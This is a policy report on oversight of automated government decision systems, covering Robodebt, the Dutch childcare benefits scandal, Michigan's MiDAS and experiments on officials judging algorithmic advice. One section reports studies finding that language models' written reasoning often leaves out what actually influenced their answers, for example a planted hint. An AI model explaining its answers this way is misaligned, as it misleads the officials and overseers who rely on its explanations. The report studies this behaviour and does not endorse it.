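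Independent MP Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), introduced on 7 September, would go further by requiring transparency, a right to review, and human oversight with the power to override high-risk decisions. Chaney points to aged care, where she says an algorithm determined people's funding for most of a year and no official could correct it. The bill would help in cases like that, where staff can see a mistake but have no power to fix it, but it would do less about mistakes that staff don't recognise.

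### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority ran its self-learning risk model before paying childcare and rent benefits. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, describes how the model worked. Staff trained it on thousands of applications that officials had already checked, and it scored each new application between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and over 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring applications by hand as they had time for.

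Later versions learned partly from the applications that earlier versions had selected. This can reinforce a mistake, because officials find more errors in the groups they check more often. The authority also added some applications chosen at random, which should have reduced the problem, though the letter doesn't give the proportion.

Like Canada's visa officers, the officials who checked these files received no information about the model's analysis, so they couldn't tell whether it had selected a file because of a suspicious claim or a low income. They asked parents for documents and meanwhile delayed the payment or increase. The authority wrongly cut the benefit if a parent didn't send the documents or if it failed to record them properly.

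Much of the harm came from how the authority treated parents after selecting them. Until late 2019 it applied the law very strictly. An official could stop a childcare benefit and reclaim it because some information was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of her own share of the costs. Suppose a parent received €9,000 in benefit, had to pay the nursery €1,000 of her own money, and paid only €900 of that. She could have to repay the full €9,000 because she was €100 short. Since the demand came from this strict reading of the law, an official who understood the risk model perfectly would still have sent it.

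The specialists who ran the model understood its parts better than its effects. They regularly evaluated its technical performance, how officials handled the selected files and how much money it brought in. The ministry admitted in 2021 that the specialists had not thought enough about the model's purpose or its output as a whole. Staff began to consider these in 2018 but did so properly only at the end of 2019, when an advisory committee asked questions. They then found that the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare applications came disproportionately from single parents, people without Dutch citizenship and families with incomes below €20,000.

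Staff knowingly included citizenship as a factor in 2013, partly because of a recent fraud in which a gang had brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits. The deputy national ombudsman questioned it that same year. After an explanation from the authority, the deputy concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. The authority dropped the factor from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped predict errors. The technical check worked as its designers intended, but they had not designed it to test whether the factor was lawful.

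In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that the tax authority's use of nationality to select people for extra checks was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the finance minister. Its investigation shows how hard it is to check a system from outside. In 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality for this purpose, and it did not correct this until April 2019. Nobody had documented how staff trained the model before March 2016, so the regulator could not verify what the earlier versions used.

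The ministry was still learning about the model after switching it off. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) identified another factor connected with nationality, the age of a person's citizen service number, which the authority had used to estimate how long someone had lived in the Netherlands. The letter also revealed that fraud investigation teams had received the risk scores, although the ministry had told parliament four months earlier that those investigations did not use the model. Of the three failures, this one shows most clearly that an organisation did not understand its own system.

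In 2022 the ministry compared the roughly 79,000 people whom officials had checked after selection between 2014 and 2019 with everyone who received the benefits. Single people, people with low incomes and people without Dutch citizenship were over-represented among those checked. Staff could have made this simple comparison after the first few monthly runs in 2013. It would have given managers a reason to remove the citizenship factor, but not to stop reclaiming whole benefits.

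It also would not have covered the other ways in which the authority accused parents. Special teams investigated childcare providers suspected of organised fraud, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that these teams had also used nationality unlawfully. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht*, found failures well beyond software. It blamed all three branches of the state for being blind to people and the law in a harsh political climate.

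The ministry concluded that officials needed to know more. In September 2021 it decided to try a new method on 500 applications for rent benefit. The method used fixed warning signs, such as three rent changes in quick succession. Officials knew why they had received each file and told the applicant. The ministry also wanted data specialists and the officials who check files to exchange information regularly. These changes would help an official recognise a false alarm, but they depend on a law that lets the official respond reasonably to a real but minor mistake.

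### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software searched for discrepancies in claimants' records and could decide by itself that someone had committed fraud. A federal appeals court set out the claimants' account of the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). MiDAS sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which people who had stopped claiming often no longer checked. It treated anyone who didn't answer within ten days as having committed fraud. It also spread earnings over a whole quarter, so a person who worked in January and honestly claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden her wages.

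Michigan made the same arithmetical mistake as Robodebt, but with the more serious accusation of fraud. A discrepancy may show that the state overpaid someone, but fraud requires an intention to deceive, and a lack of response from an account someone no longer uses is not evidence of that. The state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that it had imposed large fines automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024).

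The system ran this way until August 2015. Bridge Magazine reported that an internal review of more than 20,000 fraud findings then showed a 93% error rate. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a similar figure, 92%, based on the state auditor's finding that only 8% of appeals confirmed the fraud. People who appeal are probably more likely to be innocent, so the appeals are weaker evidence than the review.

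The agency's wider review, finished in 2017, put the error rate at 85% for about 40,000 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% for about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that human involvement greatly reduced errors. The error rate was still unacceptable with staff involved, so a rule that someone must look at each case would not have been enough.

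The agency would have needed very little understanding to discover the errors. If a caseworker had properly re-examined 20 of the first findings, she would probably have found about 19 of them wrong. The agency could have done this in October 2013, before it sent any letters, instead of waiting for complaints. Complaints were an unreliable warning because many people couldn't appeal in time. The state auditor found that the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014.

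The agency also had a financial reason not to check whether the fraud findings were correct. After the recession, it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 (University of Michigan, 2024). In about a year after MiDAS went into use, the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million. A manager could read that growth as success in catching fraud or as a sign that people were being falsely accused. This does not prove that officials knew the findings were false, but an agency that profits from its mistakes should not be the only one checking for them.

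The courts were slow to provide a remedy. In early 2017, the state settled one lawsuit, brought on behalf of a trade union, a legal charity and several of the accused. In a separate class action that began in 2015, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state argued that it did not have to pay damages. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2022 (Michigan Public, 2022), and the state then agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024.

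Most of the people accused through the computer system got nothing from that settlement, which covered only those whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, about 8,100 of the roughly 40,000 people accused were covered. The settlement averaged less than $2,500 for each of them, before lawyers' fees.

### Which checks could have worked, and when

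| Fault | Check that could have caught it | Earliest realistic date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt had no legal basis for averaging | Independent legal opinion on the method actually planned | Early 2015, before Cabinet approved it |
| Averaging created false debts | Comparison with old files that contained payslips | The 2015 pilots |
| The Dutch model singled out poorer people and non-citizens | Comparison of selected applicants with all applicants | 2013, after the first monthly runs |
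| Dutch officials reclaimed whole benefits over small mistakes | Legal review of the penalties, separate from the model | 2013 or earlier |
| Michigan treated discrepancies as fraud | Re-examination of a small sample by caseworkers | October 2013, before the first letters |
| Michigan's claimants did not see its questions | Count of how many people opened the questionnaire | The first weeks of use |

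The legal opinion is the only one of these checks that an official investigation has directly endorsed as a way to prevent the harm. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought competent independent advice would very likely have stopped Cabinet from approving Robodebt without a change in the law. The change would have had to apply to past years, and the Royal Commission expected that Parliament and the public would have opposed it.

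All six checks were possible before launch or soon after. None of the three systems worked well at first and then went wrong because of an unnoticed update. Retraining even reduced the importance of citizenship in the Dutch model. The cases are therefore good evidence for thorough checks at the start, and weaker evidence that checks must continue. Repeating the checks would still have given the agencies more chances to stop. Robodebt lasted about four years and the Dutch model more than six, so even an annual review would have happened several times.

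These cases are also a skewed sample, because governments hold inquiries when a failure is large, long-running and embarrassing. If a model gradually becomes worse at judging seasonal workers' claims, a few hundred people may lose money without learning that others lost it for the same reason. The lack of well-known cases like this doesn't show that they never happen.

A check also needs consequences, because staff at Human Services could have passed a planted-error test, in which testers hide known mistakes among realistic cases, and still have had no power to end averaging. A law could instead require an agency to pause a system when an outside reviewer finds more than a set share of decisions wrong, such as 20 in a random sample of 200. Michigan's system, with its 93% error rate, would have had about 186 wrong decisions in a sample that size. The law would have to define an error by what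 the person was actually entitled to. The Ombudsman accepted Robodebt's debts as accurate "based on the available information", a standard under which the woman who truthfully reported no earnings owed A$5,850.

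## Can officials keep understanding the systems they oversee?

A reviewer can stop a bad system only if she can tell its wrong decisions from its right ones. Researchers usually test this ability by giving people a score or advice and watching when they accept it. Most of these experiments last between half an hour and a little over a year, so they show better whether officials can understand a system now than whether they will still understand it after five years of updates.

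### Telling good advice from bad

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for food assistance but don't decide their claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules, on topics where government agencies often make mistakes. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers set the suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% were correct.

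The suggestions helped overall. Caseworkers got 49% of the questions right on their own and about 70% with a chatbot, and even the worst chatbots raised their accuracy by 8 percentage points. But wrong suggestions lowered accuracy a lot, especially on questions that caseworkers could have answered by themselves. The last column of this table, calculated from the other three, gives how accurate a chatbot would need to be on each kind of question to raise caseworkers' accuracy overall.

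| Questions | Right when working alone | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The row for easy questions is a rough estimate because it covers only four questions. The pattern still makes sense, since bad advice can lower an expert's accuracy much more than that of someone who would otherwise be guessing.

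The caseworkers had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its real accuracy and their estimate was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots, so they also rejected good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% correctly. Their inability to judge the advice led to both automation bias and undue suspicion.

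Government officials might do better, since they usually work on fewer programmes and know the rules in more depth. They can also look things up, which the researchers asked the caseworkers not to do. But years of experience made only a small difference in this study, so an agency shouldn't assume its senior staff will notice when a tool is bad.

### Do explanations improve understanding?

Officials may choose not to read an explanation even when one is available. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants played lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to find out why an AI system had rated one borrower as riskier than another, although the explanation could have revealed that race or gender played a part. They were most likely to skip the explanation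 when their bonus depended on the loan being repaid. Benefits investigators might have a similar reason to skip explanations if their agency judges them by the money they recover.

Officials who see an explanation may not change their minds. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Explanations had no effect on how far the officers trusted the recommendations. Trust depended instead on whether a recommendation agreed with the officer's own professional judgment. The explanations may still have been useful, because a good explanation should raise trust in sound advice and lower it in unsound advice, and the two effects could cancel out.

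The best-known experiment measured understanding more directly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked several thousand people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. Depending on the group, the model used two or eight facts about each apartment and showed or hid the weight it gave each fact. People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at predicting its estimates. But they were no better than the others at deciding when to follow it, and people who could see the weights were worse at noticing large mistakes on odd cases, such as a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted them.

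On this evidence, an official may be able to predict what a system will do without being able to find its errors. Lawmakers who require simple models would therefore still need to check whether staff can spot a bad result.

Explanations seem to work better when they are quick to verify. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), an opinion article by the psychologist Nicolas Spatola, cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, notably when using the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided and when people have a reason to scrutinise the output. An official can check "this form arrived nine days late" by looking at the date stamp. But she can't check a chart of forty weights against the file, and she will probably stop opening such charts after the first dozen.

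### Do language models give their real reasons?

A language model can explain its answer in fluent prose, which an official may find easier to follow than a chart. But the model generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text, and the explanation may not describe what produced the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning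 justified the answer on other grounds.

Another 2025 study, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, by Arcuschin and colleagues, used ordinary questions without hints. The researchers asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then swapped the two and asked again. If a model regularly answers yes to both questions, with a plausible argument each time, those arguments cannot be the real reasons for its answers. This happened in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, a small model, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

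Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks unreliable on one test and almost perfect on the other. The first test counts only answers that a hint has already changed, while the second detects only reasoning that leads to a contradiction. A supplier's claim of "99% faithful explanations" is of little use to an agency unless the supplier also describes the test. Developers have since replaced these models, and neither study used government files, so an agency would need figures for its own tool and kind of case.

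An official might use a model to recommend decisions on asylum claims, which goes further than the British tools do. In one file, an earlier caseworker has left a note that reads "probably refuse". The model recommends refusal and cites two inconsistent dates in the interview. The official checks the dates and finds that they are inconsistent, so she sees nothing wrong. To find out whether the note influenced the recommendation, she would have to remove it and run the file again several times, because the output can vary between runs. If the model then usually recommends approval, the note affected the original recommendation and the explanation left it out.

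An official can judge a tool's answer more reliably when the tool quotes evidence that she can check. If a chatbot cites a paragraph of the benefit rules, she can read it and decide whether it supports the answer, even if she doesn't know how the chatbot produced it. Gosciak and colleagues suggest giving caseworkers such quotations and are studying whether they improve accuracy. But a quotation helps her understand the case more than the system. She won't learn from it that the chatbot tends to overlook a particular exception.

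### Does understanding improve decisions?

The most encouraging evidence about public officials comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect in a Colorado county. Teams of about six social workers had a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to each family. For randomly selected families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the child's predicted risk of removal to foster care. Hospital treatment for children's injuries fell by 29% when teams had the score, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. Investigations of Black children also became less disproportionate.

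Because the score already summarised the family's history, the social workers could give more attention to what was new in the latest report and to which adult had custody. They did not simply follow the score, and correctly identified some children with high scores who were at low risk of harm. Grimon and Mills note that the workers had helped to design the tool and knew what information the score included and left out.

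This is roughly what supporters of trained oversight hope for, but the trial can't show how much the workers' knowledge of how the score worked contributed, because the researchers randomised only access to the score. Measuring that would have required giving some teams the score with an explanation and others the score without one.

A second trial supports the same conclusion. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who saw a risk score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities grew.

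Other caseworkers have largely ignored such scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, and they seldom changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too heavily on old records and lacked context. This criticism is fair for many risk scores, so the caseworkers understood something about the tool. But the same criticism could be used to dismiss any unwelcome score, including a correct warning.

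*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) examines how staff responded when a real system went wrong, a rare case that the same team first described in 2020. A software fault had miscalculated some of the risk scores shown to child-abuse hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, presumably because they could see that it didn't fit the rest of the file. The newer trials tested scores in deliberate experiments, but they measured the benefit of a working tool and did not plant faults in it.

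The Allegheny result is encouraging evidence that officials can catch errors that stand out in a single case. It is weaker evidence that they can catch faults that show up only across many files, such as the invented agency's unreliable scores for seasonal workers.

### Following advice that one knows to be biased

The European Commission's research centre tested what professionals do when they know about a system's fault in advance. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. About a third had no tool, about a third had a tool that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest had a "fair" tool that left both out.

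The researchers told participants which tool they had, and warned users of the discriminatory tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed participants how much weight the tool gave each characteristic. Few officials learn this much about a system's bias. Yet participants followed the discriminatory tool as readily as the fair one. Those who worked without a tool favoured women, those with the fair tool showed no preference, and those with the discriminatory tool favoured men. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

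The participants' pay complicates this conclusion. They earned more if the applicants they chose did well in a sums test or repaid more money. Most would have earned significantly more by following either tool completely, so they had a financial reason to go along with the biased one. In later interviews, 13 of them said they represented their employer's perspective, and they asked for better guidance on when to override AI. An official clearly told to reject discriminatory advice might behave differently. The study is good evidence that telling people about a bias doesn't by itself stop them from acting on it, but weaker evidence about what trained officials with a legal duty would do.

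Biased advice is more dangerous if people accept it selectively. In 2023, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc published three Dutch experiments that tested for automation bias and for selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it matches one's stereotypes. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They gave an algorithm's prediction no more weight than a human expert's, so the experiments found no automation bias. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

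When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with civil servants, the selective pattern did not appear. They ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, awareness of discrimination can change officials' behaviour, but it took a national scandal to raise that awareness, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

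Later studies have not settled how common selective adherence is. The Dutch police officers followed advice that confirmed their professional judgment, which is not necessarily prejudice. The Commission's researchers found that people's own preferences influenced their choices about equally with or without a tool. The tools seem to have added their own bias without strengthening those preferences.

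Officials can also understand a prediction and use it for something its designers did not intend. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analysed an experiment from 2013 and 2014 in which 86 caseworkers at Swiss employment offices dealt with 3,183 job seekers. For a random half of the cases, the caseworkers saw a prediction of how long the person would stay unemployed. The employment service wanted them to help those at risk of long unemployment. The caseworkers learned from the predictions, but they gave the extra help to people predicted to find work quickly.

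Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers wanted to avoid blame. If a job seeker with a prediction of 60 days is still unemployed after 120, a supervisor may ask what went wrong, whereas nobody is surprised if a difficult case takes a year. More training on the model would not have changed this, and might even have made caseworkers better at avoiding blame.

### Does skill fade?

Officials may understand a system when it is introduced but later lose the ability to check it because they no longer do the work themselves. The most thorough field studies of this risk come from medicine. They follow doctors who perform colonoscopies, examining the bowel with a camera, with the help of software that marks possible growths on the screen.

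Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. The doctors worked without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The figures are the share of examinations in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
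| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that the less experienced doctors improved while they had the software but neither gained nor lost skill after it was removed. The experienced doctors did not change significantly at any stage.

An earlier Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced the software. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share in which 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises several objections from critics. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did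 not report how long the doctors spent looking. If the doctors had lost skill, one would also expect the number of adenomas found per examination to fall significantly, but it didn't.

The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one. For experienced doctors, its margin of error before adjustment includes anything between a slight improvement and a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish decline. Some less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, in two cases fewer than 20. Together, the studies suggest that any loss of skill over months is moderate at most, but they provide little evidence about loss over years.

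Beginners may face a greater risk than experts, because they might never acquire the skill. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 programmers, in which those with an AI assistant understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Those who used the assistant passively did worst. A puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), found that people asked for more help when asking cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Part of that difference could be because weaker players ask more often. Both studies tested short-term learning, but an agency puts new recruits in a similar position when it gives them an AI tool in their first week.

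*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers at a child-abuse hotline made decisions that matched a tool's risk scores more closely than did those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. This doesn't show that the senior workers were right to differ, and they were also far more likely to order an investigation. But as they leave, the office will eventually have nobody who has done the job without the scores.

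The medical results apply only partly to government. Doctors in these studies still looked at every patient's bowel, so they kept practising even with the software on. An official may stop practising altogether. Canada's visa system automatically finds some applicants eligible, so its officers see fewer straightforward cases from which to learn what a normal one looks like. Doctors can also send a growth to a laboratory and learn within days whether they were right, but a benefits official who refuses an honest claimant may never learn of the mistake unless the claimant appeals. Both differences suggest that officials could lose skill faster than doctors do, but none of these studies measured that.

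### Optimistic and pessimistic readings

Optimists think training, time and better interfaces would solve much of the problem. A trial in Colorado offers some support for this view, though not for the tool it tested. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), eight officials drafted follow-up questions on old unemployment claims, with a language model in some weeks and without it in others. All eight called the tool useful, but it saved them an average of four seconds per draft, and senior colleagues who compared the drafts without knowing their origin saw no clear difference in quality.

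The same colleagues also compared questions the eight officials had written without AI with those the agency had originally sent in the same cases. They preferred the officials' new questions 56% of the time and the original ones 26%. During the trial, the officials had no backlog and could see the relevant facts on one screen. That may be why they wrote better questions, but the agency had also chosen the participants, and people tend to take more care when researchers are watching. If working conditions made the difference, an agency could improve its officials' judgment without buying anything.

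A tool's interface also affects how much people rely on it. Spatola reports that, over time, people came to rely more on tools that gave direct answers than on tools that supported their own thinking. When the answers later became wrong, people used to relying on the tool missed even obvious errors. He gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. His finding supports a technique Green considers promising, in which officials record their own view first.

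Pessimists reply that no agency with a large caseload will pay for such conditions, and that better systems make review harder. Suppose an official catches 60% of a system's mistakes and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct decisions. If the system is right 90% of the time, then in 1,000 decisions she corrects 60 of the 100 errors and adds 18 of her own, so the total falls from 100 to 58. If the agency then buys a system that is right 99% of the time, she corrects 6 of the 10 errors but adds about 20, so the total rises from 10 to about 24. At this level of skill, her review reduces errors only if the system is wrong in more than about 3% of cases.

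The Los Angeles caseworkers were already in this position. With chatbots that were at least 96% accurate, they got 76% of the answers right, and they would have done much better by accepting every suggestion. This supports Green's doubts about relying on officials to correct individual outputs. It is a weaker objection to having analysts who understand the system, because analysts compare groups rather than second-guess single files. Accuracy rates also treat all errors alike, but an agency might accept making 20 unnecessary payments to prevent 6 wrongful refusals.

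So far, the optimistic reading fits best where officials have information the system lacks, as the social workers did, and the system is wrong fairly often, while the pessimistic reading fits better where both see the same data and errors are rare. A long enough trial could help decide between them. An agency would randomly assign some offices to receive training after every update and enough time for each file, leave the other offices as they were, and compare how many errors each group corrected and how many it added. If the trained offices were still clearly ahead after two years, several updates and a normal backlog, that would support the optimistic reading. If their lead disappeared once the backlog returned or the system improved, training would be a weak safeguard, and the agency would do better to spend the money on analysts.

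## How can an agency test whether its staff understand a system?

Even Canada's strictest rule requires only proof that staff completed their training. To find out what staff can do after training, an agency has to give them tasks with known answers. Predicting a system's behaviour, explaining it and finding its errors are different skills, so an agency needs more than one kind of test.

### Predicting a result and what would change it

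The simplest test is to show an official a file with the score hidden and ask what the system will do with it. The agency has to choose the files carefully. The invented benefits agency's model flags 800 of 10,000 claimants, so an official who always predicts "no flag" would be right about 92% of the time on randomly selected files, but only 50% of the time if half the files were flagged ones.

A harder test is to ask what would change the result. The agency might show an official a flagged claimant's file with four possible changes to it and ask which would remove the flag. It can check her answers by rerunning the model on each altered file. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, lists similar questions that staff should be able to answer in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention*: how the output changes if certain variables change, which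 inputs matter most, which groups the algorithm may flag more often and how often it makes mistakes. The last two test an official's understanding of the system, because she can't work out the answers from a single file.

An official can do well on these questions and still not notice when the model is wrong. In the apartment-price experiment, the people who best predicted the model's output were no better at deciding when to follow it. A language model's output can vary between runs, so the agency would have to run each altered file perhaps 20 times and accept the most common result as the right answer.

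Somebody also has to know the system well enough to write the correct answers for the test. In August 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) wrote to the Dutch tax authority about the more than 100 tools it uses to select cases for extra attention (*Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*). The oldest tool dates from the mid-1990s. For over a quarter of the tools, the tax authority did not know or did not report how many selection rules the tool contained. An analyst would have to reconstruct how such a tool works before the agency could test officials on it.

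Some agencies, such as Canada's immigration department, deliberately withhold a tool's selection rules from their officials. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, a study of risk selection by Dutch public bodies, found the same practice in the Netherlands. Prediction questions would be pointless for these officials. The agency should ask its analysts those questions instead, and test the officials on whether they can find errors in a file.

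### Finding planted errors

Airport security has used planted errors to test staff. The EDPS's 2025 report on human oversight describes Threat Image Projection, in which software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and screeners learn immediately whether they caught each one. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests a version for algorithms called "mystery shopping", where an agency repeatedly introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether staff detect them.

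The errors an agency plants largely determine what the test measures. The Dutch draft mentions a misplaced comma that makes an amount look fraudulent, and an empty address field that belongs to someone with a protected address. A careful official could catch both without knowing anything about the system. To test whether officials understand the system, the agency should also plant errors the system typically makes, such as a fraud flag caused only by a seasonal worker's gap in earnings.

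Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether officials can find mistakes, but the results can overstate their ability. Testers can plant only faults that somebody has thought of, and officials read more carefully when they know they are being tested. A short test also needs many errors, while real errors may be rare, and the EDPS warns that people become less vigilant when a system seldom fails obviously. An agency can reduce these problems by mixing planted files into ordinary work over several months. It must then ensure that nobody pays an invented claimant and that the test doesn't harm real ones.

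Analysts need a different test, because their job is to find faults that show up only across many files. A tester could take a copy of last quarter's data, add ten points to every seasonal worker's score, and see whether the analysts notice.

### Deciding cases without the system

Both regulators suggest that officials regularly decide some cases without the system. This shows whether they can still do the work themselves, which matters if skill fades. The agency needs reliable answers to check theirs against, for instance from two experienced colleagues who decide each case independently. An official could do very well on this test without knowing anything about the software.

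The agency learns more if it compares decisions made with and without the score. Suppose it takes 80 borderline files with high scores and shows officials the score on a random 40. If officials refuse 10 of the 40 claims when they can't see the score and 22 when they can, the score is changing many decisions. The agency can then check whether officials make better decisions with the score.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also suggests giving officials some random cases that the algorithm did not select, so that they can't assume every file is suspicious. According to the study of Dutch public bodies, one organisation already does this. An interviewee there said that staff who see only offenders start to think that people in general are inclined to break the rules, and considered the random checks necessary despite their cost. Another organisation doesn't tell its advisers a client's score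 or whether the client was added at random.

### Analysing overrides

The easiest method is to count how often officials reject the system's output, because the agency may already have the records. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats this override rate only as a starting point for further investigation. It cites the Polish employment service, where advisers rarely changed an algorithm's profile of a job seeker, partly because they were afraid to. They knew from their handbook that the system recorded every change, and a trainer had warned them that the ministry would check.

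To interpret the rejection rate, an agency has to check a sample of the outputs that officials accepted as well as those they rejected. Suppose officials reject 50 of 1,000 outputs and are right about 45 of them. The agency then rechecks 200 of the 950 accepted outputs and finds 20 wrong. At that error rate, officials missed about 95 errors. Although 90% of their rejections were correct, they caught only 45 of roughly 140 errors, or about a third.

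### What the European regulators recommend

The EDPS put several of these methods into a checklist for EU institutions in May 2026. It is a voluntary self-assessment, which the EDPS says is "not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool". One part covers any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people. Among other things, it recommends that an institution:

- train users with exercises based on known failures;
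- periodically test how they decide without the system;
- track indicators such as the error detection rate and the override frequency, and report them to management;
- reassess its human oversight whenever it updates the system;
- have more than one person independently review high-stakes decisions, and record how often they disagree.

The other part covers operators with authority to intervene. The institution should regularly plant anomalies and record how accurately and quickly operators respond. It should also analyse every override, audit a sample of decision logs, limit each operator's workload per shift, and let operators halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

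The list is sensible, but the EDPS does not say how many anomalies to plant or what result is good enough, so an institution could claim to have followed that recommendation after planting very few. The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for decision logs. That is too little for an office that makes 200 decisions a year, since 20 files will reveal only very common errors, and probably more than necessary for one that makes 100,000. Recording how quickly officials decide could also do harm if managers reward speed, because an official who needs ten minutes to find a subtle fault may be better than one who approves in ten seconds. The EDPS also recommends rotating operators between tasks to keep them alert, but people who move often have less time to learn where a particular system fails.

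The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises it as requiring training, real authority to override decisions, and monitoring with metrics that include override rates. But the authority's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), calls the document practical guidance and education. The authority's *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that several organisations had asked for clarity about the document's legal status during the consultation.

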